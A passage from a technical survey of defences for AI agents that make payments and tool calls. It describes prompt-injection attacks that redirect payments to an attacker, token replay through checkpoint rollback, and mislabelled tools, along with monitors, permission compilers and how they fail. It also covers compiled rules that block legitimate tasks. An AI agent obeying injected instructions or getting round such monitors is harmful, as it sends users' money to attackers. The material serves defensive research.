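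|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CapLease's use record only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

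The 100% figure for SUDP depends on the assumption that software can create a new grant from the user's earlier confirmation. In the procedure Yu and colleagues describe, the user's device signs every grant, so a second transfer would need a second approval. A user might approve the second transfer by mistake, but CapLease would not prevent that either, because a second approval counts as a new confirmation event.

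The most informative comparison is with Server Ledger, which keeps the same records as CapLease and applies the same state changes. CapLease gives the executor an authenticated document listing the terms of the authorization, whereas Server Ledger gives it only a reference to the record and checks the terms on the server. The results are identical, so the protection comes from the lasting record and the atomic updates, not from the form of the token. A company that already runs a central authorization service could add this record without adopting a new token format.

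The rates of 0% and 100% mostly follow from what each system stores. They confirm that the designs work as intended, but they don't predict how often failures would happen in everyday use.

The record of spent tokens also has to be stored where restoring the agent can't roll it back. Many agent frameworks let a user restore an agent to an earlier checkpoint, which can put a spent token back into its context. In a small experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a service that checked only the token's signature accepted a spent token in both attempts, while a service that kept its own record of spent tokens refused every attempt.

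Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, found that the AP2 payment protocol specification did not then require verifiers to keep a record of used nonces. Their verifier added an atomic record of them and a check that each mandate matched its merchant and task, and it stopped every attack they simulated. But a nonce identifies only one mandate, so if software issued a second mandate for the same approval, the nonce record alone would not link it to the first.

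### Delegation and revocation

An agent may pass the transfer to another agent. If both held a copy of the permission, each could use it once. To prevent this, CapLease creates a child permission under the same α and takes the child's budget from the parent's. The child can have a narrower scope or an earlier expiry, but it cannot change the action or the confirmation. If the parent has a budget of one, an agent that delegates the transfer can no longer make it itself.

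Revocation uses the same ledger. If the user revokes the permission while the slot is still Issued, no executor can prepare it. If an executor prepares the slot first, the revocation is too late, and recovery continues with the existing key. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 races between revocation and preparation across CapLease and Server Ledger and found no violations.

The ledger cannot stop work that another service has already accepted. An agent may have left a message in a queue, scheduled a job or reserved something before the user cancelled the task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that cancelling the task, ending the agent's process and revoking its token can all succeed while this work continues. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect after cancellation alone, and after the issuer stopped granting new authority. It failed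 only when the service carrying it out also refused the old authority.

A service may check authority when it accepts a request or when it carries out the request. Zhu and colleagues point out that in the first case, withdrawing authority later does not invalidate the accepted request. A user who wants to be able to stop a scheduled payment therefore needs a bank that checks authority again on the payment date or offers a way to cancel the payment.

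### Equivalent calls and wrong labels

The ledger can detect a repeated request only if both versions of the call have the same σ, but agents do not always write a call the same way twice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, an agent was restored to a point before it made a transfer. When it repeated the transfer, it generated a new reference number, and the bank accepted the transfer as a new one in all 10 trials. The canonical form therefore has to leave out any reference number that only labels the request.

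Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that did not, across 27 high-risk tools. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%. They did not merge any calls with different effects, a mistake that could block a legitimate payment. However, someone has to write and maintain rules for every tool, and CapLease rejects calls that remain ambiguous.

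CapLease protects calls that the policy classifies as high-risk, so a payment tool wrongly labelled read-only can avoid the checks. With correct tool descriptions and provenance, none of 9,584 security cases led to an unsafe action. The share of unsafe cases rose to 97.1% when the researchers marked tools with side effects as read-only, 94.1% when they treated outside content as if it came from the user, and 1.5% when they omitted the organization's policy.

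Authenticating the description stops someone from changing the label later. In a separate test, it blocked all 27 attempts to downgrade a high-risk tool's label. It does not help if the original label was wrong, which can happen without an attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a mismatch between a tool's description and its code may come from ordinary documentation drift. The presence of a label is also weak evidence that anyone considered it carefully. In Trofimov and Novikov's count, one publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, and each of those tools had all four labels filled in.

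### Continuing after a refusal

When the ledger rejects a second transfer, the agent needs the reason. If the first transfer already went through, the agent can report success and stop. If the recipient has changed since the user's approval, the agent needs a new confirmation. Without the reason, the agent can't distinguish these cases and may keep retrying or give up on a task it could have finished.

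Xu and colleagues tested structured feedback on 100 tasks under attack. Agents safely completed 9% of the tasks without it, 37% with it, and 55% when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan. On a smaller set of 35 tasks, no form of feedback led to an unsafe effect.

Feedback also helped in two other systems, but by different amounts. In tests of *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, detailed feedback raised completion after a refusal from 32.5% to 50%, and no attack succeeded with or without it. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls against formally verified rules, feedback increased recoveries only from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. That rate counts individual actions rather than whole tasks, and an agent can recover only if it can supply what was missing, for example by looking up the user or obtaining confirmation.

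## Checking each call against fixed rules

A record of use prevents a second payment, but the monitor has to stop an incorrect first payment. It does this using fixed rules instead of a language model.

### What the monitor decides

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with a monitor of this kind. Its decision is a function with four inputs and three possible outcomes:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or refuse

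In the electricity bill example, the tool is send_money and the arguments are the payee's account number and 100. The state includes what the agent has done so far and the mode the user has chosen, such as read-only. "Ask" means the call waits until the user or the surrounding application confirms it. The same inputs always give the same outcome, so a developer can test the rules in advance and trace any refusal to the rule that caused it.

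A rule applies when all its conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state are met. Agentao first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions and, in read-only mode, every tool without a read-only label. It then checks the restrictions for the current task, then the general rules of the user or application, and finally the defaults for the mode. A general rule that allows payments therefore can't override a ban on payments in one task.

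Agentao blocks malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. But if no rule matches a known tool and nobody has marked that tool as needing confirmation, the call runs. A harmful call can therefore run if someone forgot to write the rule that would block it.

Fixed rules are not necessarily more accurate than a model. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts about tools and tasks to a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. All three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, though the test was small and all three had a complete policy to apply. The main security advantage of fixed rules is that an attacker can't use persuasive text to change the decision.

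### Keeping the monitor out of the model's reach

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides a call into three steps. The model proposes the call, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted program executes it. If the checker works correctly and every call passes through it, nothing the model writes can make a refused call run, though the model may keep proposing harmful calls, such as payments to a thief.

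This guarantee is weak if the model can change what the checker relies on. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) takes its facts about authority from records that trusted software keeps about the tools, the task and the data, so the model can't change the decision by adding "the user approved this" to a call. *Agenra* (2026) lets the agent request calls but not change the policy or issue approvals.

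The monitor also has to see what a call actually does. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the harness runs tools sees only the actions the agent declares. If the agent asks to run a script, for example, the monitor sees the request but not what the script then does. Kairos therefore checks everything that enters or leaves the isolated environment where the agent runs.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated models that ranged from very resistant to very obedient to injected text. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against the most resistant model and 98.2% of the time against the most obedient. With their strictest monitor, those rates were 0.5% and 7.7%. The researchers chose how the simulated models behaved, but they also tested real ones.

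### Why a list of tool names is too coarse

The simplest policy is a list of the tools an agent may use. The early test of least privilege on AgentDojo showed that such a list can't stop a within-tool attack, in which the attacker leaves the agent using a permitted tool but changes an argument, such as the recipient.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, sorted AgentDojo's original 629 cases by the tools each attack needs. In 524 cases, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. In 85, it uses only the task's tools but changes their arguments. The other 20 fit neither description. Attacks that change only the arguments are more common in the banking cases, where they make up 42 of 144.

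Aljumaily and colleagues compared four monitors of increasing strictness. They first counted how many of 33 harmful calls each monitor would allow, then ran attacks on agents based on two open models. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Monitor | Harmful calls allowed, of 33 | Attack success with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 86% |
| List of tool names | 27 | 67% |
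| Simple argument checks | 18 | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 | 8% |

Simple checks fail when they match text too loosely. For instance, a rule that accepts any address ending in "company.com" also accepts one at "notcompany.com". The simple and hardened checks performed about equally against the real model because the attacks did not vary how an argument was written. In a simulation where the attacker did vary it, over up to 25 attempts, the attack success rate was 84.6% with the simple checks and 30.8% with the hardened ones.

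With permissions tied to the task, the model still proposed the attacker's call in 84% of runs, but the monitor blocked most of these calls. All the attacks that still succeeded came from one task, in which the attacker falsified the text of a report the user had asked for. The tool and the destination were correct, so the monitor allowed the call.

A limit on the number of calls does not solve the problem either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose user approves a reply to an email. The approval permits one use of the sending tool, with any arguments. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the user's own reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the monitor blocks any injected message that differs from it. Dongol checked the paper's proofs with the proof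 assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### How ToolFence writes a permission

ToolFence permits a specific kind of call for a specific task. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate language model called the compiler receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It lists the capabilities that the task needs, each in this form:

γ = (tool, op, ef, r, E, κ, {pⱼ ↦ βⱼ})

Here op is the operation and ef is its effect, such as reading, communicating or moving money. The flag r marks a permission as reusable, E lists the evidence that the call depends on, and κ is the call budget, the number of times the call may run. Each parameter pⱼ has a binding βⱼ, which restricts its value. Trusted software replaces the compiler's entries for operation, effect and reusability with its own, so the compiler can't label a payment as a read.

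A fixed binding requires the exact value that appears in the user's request or in a trusted record from before the task began. In the electricity bill example, the $100 amount has a fixed binding because the user stated it. A derived binding requires a value from a named source, such as the payee field of the bill. The source tool must have produced that value in the current session. If the tool has not run yet, the monitor refuses the call. A free binding lets the agent choose the value. It suits arguments that don't affect whom or what the call reaches, such as the wording of a payment note.

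While the agent works, the monitor maintains a state with three parts:

μ = (s, Γ, D)

The stage s records how far the task has progressed, Γ holds the capabilities with their remaining budgets, and D holds tool results. Li and colleagues describe this as a guarded coloured Petri net, a model in which typed tokens move between places when a condition holds. A tool result can supply a value for a derived binding but never create a capability. For example, an email containing "you may now pay Mallory" is added to D as text, but it doesn't add a capability to Γ.

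A proposed call c may run only if the following guard holds for some capability γ:

g(c, γ, μ) = StageOK(s, γ) ∧ ToolEffectOK(c, γ) ∧ BindOK(args(c), γ, D) ∧ (κ_free > 0)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The call must come at the right stage, use the permitted tool for the permitted effect, and have arguments that satisfy their bindings. At least one use must be available.

### Two payments of $100

Suppose the user authorizes one payment of $100 to BillPay. Γ then contains one capability for send_money, with the recipient fixed as BillPay, the amount fixed as 100, and a budget of one call. The agent also reads a planted message that names Mallory as the recipient.

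If the agent proposes send_money(BillPay, 100), all four conditions hold and the payment can go ahead. If it proposes send_money(Mallory, 100), the stage, tool, effect, amount and budget are correct, but the recipient does not match. BindOK therefore fails, and the monitor refuses the call without having to recognize the planted message as an attack.

Like CapLease, the monitor reserves the use before the legitimate payment runs, moving one unit from κ_free to κ_held in the same atomic step as the guard check. When a trusted receipt confirms the payment, the monitor marks the use as spent and advances the stage. If it verifies that the payment did not happen, it makes the use available again.

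If the outcome is unknown, the use stays in κ_held until the host finds out what happened. The agent can't pay again in the meantime, which prevents a duplicate payment but may leave the bill unpaid for longer. *Agenra* counts every admitted attempt as a use, even if the tool then fails. ToolFence's budget does not limit reads or capabilities marked as reusable.

Paying the electricity bill requires a derived binding for the recipient, because the user has not stated the account number. The binding stops the agent from paying an account named in some other email. But if an attacker can change the bill itself and put their own account in the payee field, the binding accepts it, because it checks where the account number came from, not whether it is correct.

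### Adding a missing permission

The compiler works before the agent has read anything, so it can miss a necessary step. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive first, but the compiler may not have included a search. Always refusing the search call would leave the task unfinished.

ToolFence records such a call as a pending proposal and passes it to a reviewer, normally another language model that works separately from the agent. The reviewer receives the user's request, the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the proposed values. It is instructed to refuse when it is unsure or when the agent made up a sensitive value, such as a recipient. If the reviewer approves, the monitor adds the capability. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks its actual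 arguments.

A model's judgement therefore affects security both when the compiler writes the first capabilities and when the reviewer adds one. The monitor reliably enforces the resulting permissions, even mistaken ones. The reviewer is more exposed to attack than the compiler because an attacker may already have influenced the agent that proposes the new capability. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step, and the reviewer may then grant too broad a permission.

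ToolFence can also reuse the pattern of an approved capability in later sessions. It does not carry over recipients or amounts, but a mistaken approval could still affect more than one task. *APPA* (2026) describes narrower approvals that each cover only the exact call under review. A written mandate also sets out in advance what each reviewer may permit, whether the reviewer is a person, a model or a set of rules.

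### How ToolFence performed

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. Their version of Agent Security Bench (ASB) plants instructions both in tool results and in the agent's stored memory. MCPTox hides them in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps. The table shows the rates for agents based on Qwen3-max, first without a defence and then with ToolFence.

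| Benchmark | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

ToolFence reduced success on ordinary tasks by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Under attack, agents completed more tasks with it than without it, because they could continue with the user's task after ToolFence refused a call.

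ToolFence's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is only slightly better than the 0.8% for PromptArmor, a language-model filter, so the benchmark hardly separates the two defences. The gap is wider on MCPTox, where attacks succeeded 22.4% of the time against PromptArmor and 6.1% against ToolFence. ToolFence has an advantage on MCPTox because its compiler never reads the hostile tool descriptions.

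None of these attacks targeted ToolFence specifically. The AgentDojo tests used six fixed strategies, and the AgentLAB texts had been optimized against a different model. Even so, almost three in ten of AgentLAB's long attacks succeeded.

ToolFence added a moderate delay, raising the average run time on 200 AgentDojo cases from 6.31 seconds without a defence to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, a system that separates planning from the reading of untrusted data, also had 0% attack success on AgentDojo, but it took 81.7 seconds and completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks.

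To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time in an ASB test with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| Without argument bindings | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| Without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

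The bindings provided much of the security. Without added permissions, agents completed fewer tasks than with no defence, while attack success barely changed. The reviewer's mistakes therefore weakened security only slightly in this test. A model that judged every call was almost as secure as the full system but took twice as long, so the clearest benefit of fixed rules here was speed.

In another test, Li and colleagues added the checks one at a time and ran each version of the monitor on 285 unauthorized calls. A monitor that checked only the tool accepted 254. Adding source bindings reduced this to 231, the stage check to 118 and the budget to 5. Every version accepted all 227 legitimate calls. The researchers had deliberately included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage, so these numbers do not show how common each kind of attack is. The five unauthorized calls that the full monitor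 accepted came from one task, in which the request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's "new landlord". The calls passed the checks because the account appeared to come from the user.

### Provenance for each argument

Some tasks need a single call to combine trusted and untrusted material. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page emailed to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence the recipient. A rule that judges the whole call by whether it contains untrusted material will either block this task or allow an attack that changes the recipient.

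The PACT monitor gives each argument in a tool call a role. A target is a destination, such as a recipient or a file path, while content is the material the call carries. The other roles are command, credential, selector (which picks an object) and control (which changes how a tool behaves). Each role requires a minimum level of trust. Trusted constants rank highest, followed by the user's words, then tool output, then external content.

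PACT attaches a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩ to every value. O is the set of sources, τ is the trust level and B is the set of requirements that the value still has to meet. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two values are combined, the result keeps all their sources and requirements and takes the lower trust level. A text that combines the user's notes with a web page therefore has only the trust level of the page. The tags also have to follow values from one tool to the next. When the researchers removed this tracking in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%, because a value could lose the tag showing its untrusted origin as it passed between tools.

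PACT and ToolFence would probably treat the electricity bill differently. PACT sets roles for each tool, and a payment's recipient has the role of target. Because PACT gives file contents low trust by default, it would normally refuse an account number from the bill unless a trusted procedure had confirmed it. ToolFence sets its bindings for each task, so it can accept the number because this user asked the agent to pay that bill.

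PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios when the researchers supplied the correct roles and provenance. In practice, it has to infer both, using rules where it can and a language model for ambiguous arguments. On 20 real tools, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance labels correctly.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, PACT stopped every attack and completed 46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended agent and 30.9% for CaMeL. The test had only 27 attacker goals, and the undefended agent already resisted 88.9% of them, so PACT stopped only three more attacks.

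A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent might pick the legal team's address from the company directory. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 such cases, and a monitor that checked only where each value came from allowed all of them. Their monitor, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user asked for. It stopped all 50 and still let 50 matching ordinary tasks finish.

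The researchers gave IntentFlow the correct interpretation of each request, which a deployed system would have to infer. IntentFlow also depends on hand-made lists that translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. In a separate test of network addresses, it completed only 14 of 30 ordinary tasks, but 28 when it could ask the user, who was assumed to always answer correctly.

Checking a call's destination does not make its content safe. In the main test, Ameur and colleagues ran 200 attacks, and IntentFlow stopped all but 24. Each of those 24 changed the content of a call, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file, but not its destination.

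### Using a model to describe the call

Before fixed rules can check a call, a messy task history has to be turned into facts they can use. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work but not for the decision. It describes each proposed call in a set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. Ordinary code fills in the records it can read directly from the call or its history, such as whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. The model fills in the records that require understanding text, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Code then combines these answers with "and", "or" and "not", and fixed rules allow or refuse the call.

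This limits what an injected instruction can achieve, because the model can only choose from the permitted answers. But an attack can still succeed if the model chooses the wrong one. For example, if the model records that a thief's account came from the user, the rules will be applied correctly to a false fact. PACT has the same problem when its model assigns the wrong provenance.

With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, ActGov lowered attack success from 6.1% to 0%, but also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, attack success fell from 8.6% to 0.7% and success on ordinary tasks fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

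Those results used rules that the researchers developed on other cases from the same benchmark. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks.

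## Where the rules come from and how they go wrong

A monitor enforces mistaken rules too, so it matters who or what writes them. In the three main approaches, a person writes the rules by hand, a language model generates them for each request, or a program compiles them once from an organization's existing written policy. Hand-written and compiled rules usually apply to every task. Generated rules can fit each task, but they depend on how well the model understands the request.

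### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule language for both hand-written and generated policies. Each rule has this form:

allow or forbid *tool* when {conditions}, fallback *f*

Each rule applies to one tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the electricity bill, a rule could allow send_money when the amount is 100 and the recipient is on a list of known payees. After a refusal, the fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

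Progent's monitor checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks the call if no rule applies. Agentao normally runs a known tool when no rule applies. A forgotten rule is therefore more likely to block a legitimate task in Progent and more likely to let a harmful call through in Agentao.

Some hand-written rules, such as a ban on deleting a database, make sense for every task. But writing a new policy by hand for each payment would be tedious, so Progent can have a language model do it. Like ToolFence's compiler, the model at first gets only the user's request and the list of tools.

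The policy may have to change as the agent works. If a user asks to pay a company whose account number the agent still has to look up, the first policy might allow any recipient. After the lookup, the model can restrict payments to the account it found. By then, however, the model is reading tool results that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the calls that the old policy P and the new policy P′ permit:

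A(P) = {c : P permits c}

Progent applies a policy update automatically if it is a narrowing, meaning that the old policy P already allowed every call the new policy P′ allows (A(P′) ⊆ A(P)). Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that settles questions in formal logic, compares the two policies without a language model. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. An update can still be wrong, because changing the permitted recipient from "any recipient" to a thief's account is also a narrowing.

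Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first policy alone, and to 1.0% with updates, even though every expansion was approved automatically. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also cites a 0% result for Progent with hand-written policies.

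On Agent Security Bench, model-generated policies lowered attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and hand-written ones lowered it to 0%. In most of the remaining failures, the attacker's tool had a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's. A person who knows which tools to trust can put that in a rule, but a model given only the request and the tool descriptions lacks that information. Attackers can also target the model that writes the policies. In tests of an earlier version of Progent, such attacks raised attack success on AgentDojo from 2.2% to 4.0%.

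### Compiling a written policy

Many organizations already have written procedures for tasks such as cancelling a booking. NOMOS turns such a document into rules in four passes, and only the second pass uses a language model.

The first pass, Parse, splits the document into clauses. In Extract, the model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions such as "the user has not been authenticated". It does this five times because its answers vary. Resolve checks the candidates, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced. Materialize writes the final rules, each with the clause it came from.

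A finished rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

Each rule has a condition, called the predicate, and a type, which is either "forbidden" or "precondition". A forbidden rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a precondition blocks them until it holds. If the monitor lacks the fact it needs, a precondition keeps blocking, but a forbidden rule lets the call through. The monitor takes facts only from fields in tool results and from the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

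### When "authenticate first" blocks authentication

Yu, Kim and Choi compiled two policies, one for an airline and one for a shop, from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Under the shop's policy, the agent must first authenticate the customer by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated.

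Suppose a customer wants to return an order and gives an email address. The agent proposes calling find_user_id_by_email, but the monitor blocks the call because the customer is unauthenticated. The agent then tries find_user_id_by_name_zip, and the monitor blocks that for the same reason. These are the only two tools that can authenticate anyone, so no customer is ever authenticated and the agent can do nothing in any conversation.

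Ordinary code can find this mistake without understanding the policy. A table, Enable, lists the tools that can clear each condition π. If T is the set of tools that the rule blocks, the repair is:

T′ = T \ Enable[π]

The repaired rule no longer blocks the two lookups, but it still blocks ten other tools, including the one for returns, until a lookup succeeds.

The checks found five kinds of structural defect:

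| Defect | Example | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication blocks the authentication lookups | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read | Checking a flight's status needs the user's approval | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs an argument that the tool lacks | An insurance rule covers the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
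| No available tool can satisfy the condition | The airline has an authentication rule but no authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the code can't narrow it | A compensation rule applies to all tools | 11 | 2 |

NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of the airline's candidate rules (37%) and 7 of the shop's (13%). After it merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop.

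When the researchers turned off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never work. Using a frontier model for the extraction did not solve the problem, since one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools. The deadlock check also tests only one rule at a time, so it misses pairs of rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

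### Working rules with the wrong meaning

A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. For example, a telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate.

Yu, Kim and Choi caught this by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a monitor. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to the tool for restoring a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. A developer could therefore remove the restriction on payment requests and keep the one on restoring lines.

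Replay is less likely to reveal smaller errors. One airline rule, compiled from a clause against modifying basic economy flights, also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. A rule for a travel agent was too weak. The policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. Because the user had asked the agent to send an email, the rule let an injected calendar event through.

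The policy itself can be ambiguous. Both customer service policies require the user's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes that the agent has just listed. NOMOS requires a new confirmation for every attempt. In one airline conversation, the user confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the monitor blocked the retry. ToolFence would have restored the permission after verifying that the first attempt had no effect.

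### How well compiled rules worked

The researchers measured compliance with separate hand-written rules rather than the compiled ones. The share of state-changing calls that violated a clause fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

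The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the rules, 116 instead of 353. It still completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 39.2% without the rules, although the difference could be due to chance. The shop's agent made almost as many changes with the rules as without them, and its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

Twenty-one of the 40 remaining violations at the shop fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. The monitor doesn't warn when a rule is missing, so someone has to compare the compiled rules with the original document.

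The airline test also compared sources of rules. The agent completed 42.8% of tasks with 16 hand-written rules, 46.4% with rules that a frontier model extracted for about a dollar, and 47.6% with rules extracted by a small open model that an organization can run itself. The test had only 50 tasks, so it is weak evidence about which source is best, but the extracted rules did not do noticeably worse than the hand-written ones.

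### Paying a bill when the request names no account

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) observe in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that permission systems such as Progent are hard to compare because they lack a shared formal basis. Yu, Kim and Choi compared two such systems, Progent and NOMOS, by running them on the same AgentDojo banking tasks with the same agent model.

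| Control | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent, and 12 of them involved two requests to pay a bill. One user asked the agent to pay it "like last month", and the other gave only the name of the bill file. Neither request contained an account number, so a policy generated from the request couldn't restrict payment to the right account, and it allowed payment to the attacker's.

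The compiled banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. It blocked every attempt to pay the attacker in the tasks where Progent had failed. But it also blocked the legitimate bill payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill file. A customer paying an electricity company for the first time would have the same problem, because the rule can't distinguish a legitimate new payee from an attacker.

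The comparison does not settle which system is better. A small open model wrote Progent's policies here, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o. With only 16 user tasks, the difference between Progent and NOMOS in success on ordinary tasks could be due to chance. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote the banking policy and revised it after a confirmation clause interfered with ordinary tasks.

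The 0% also leaves out some unwanted payments. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected instruction to pay but sent the money to someone in the user's transaction history. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

### Where strict rules refuse legitimate work

Yu, Kim and Choi wrote similar policies for the other three AgentDojo settings. The cost in ordinary tasks varied enormously:

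| Setting | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The main rule in each setting checks whether the user named the target of the call. Bank customers usually name the payee or have paid them before. A Slack user is more likely to ask the agent to summarize an article a colleague posted, and the agent has to find the link in the messages. An attacker's link also arrives in a message, so the rule blocks both links.

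A low refusal rate can mean that a rule isn't working. With an earlier version of the Slack rules, the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks, partly because one rule checked an argument called "recipient" and so did nothing on several tools that lacked it. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. Changing the rule to check whatever argument held the target stopped all 15 attacks but reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks to 14.3%.

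### Predicting which permissions a task needs

It may be easier to predict which permissions a task needs than to write detailed rules about arguments. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested permission prediction on 600 synthetic tasks for six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, drawn from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. A classifier predicts this list from the task description before the agent starts. The agent then receives only the predicted permissions that its department is allowed to have.

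Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on those 100 tasks after giving it six examples. RoBERTa granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. For Haiku, the figures were 42% and 11%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

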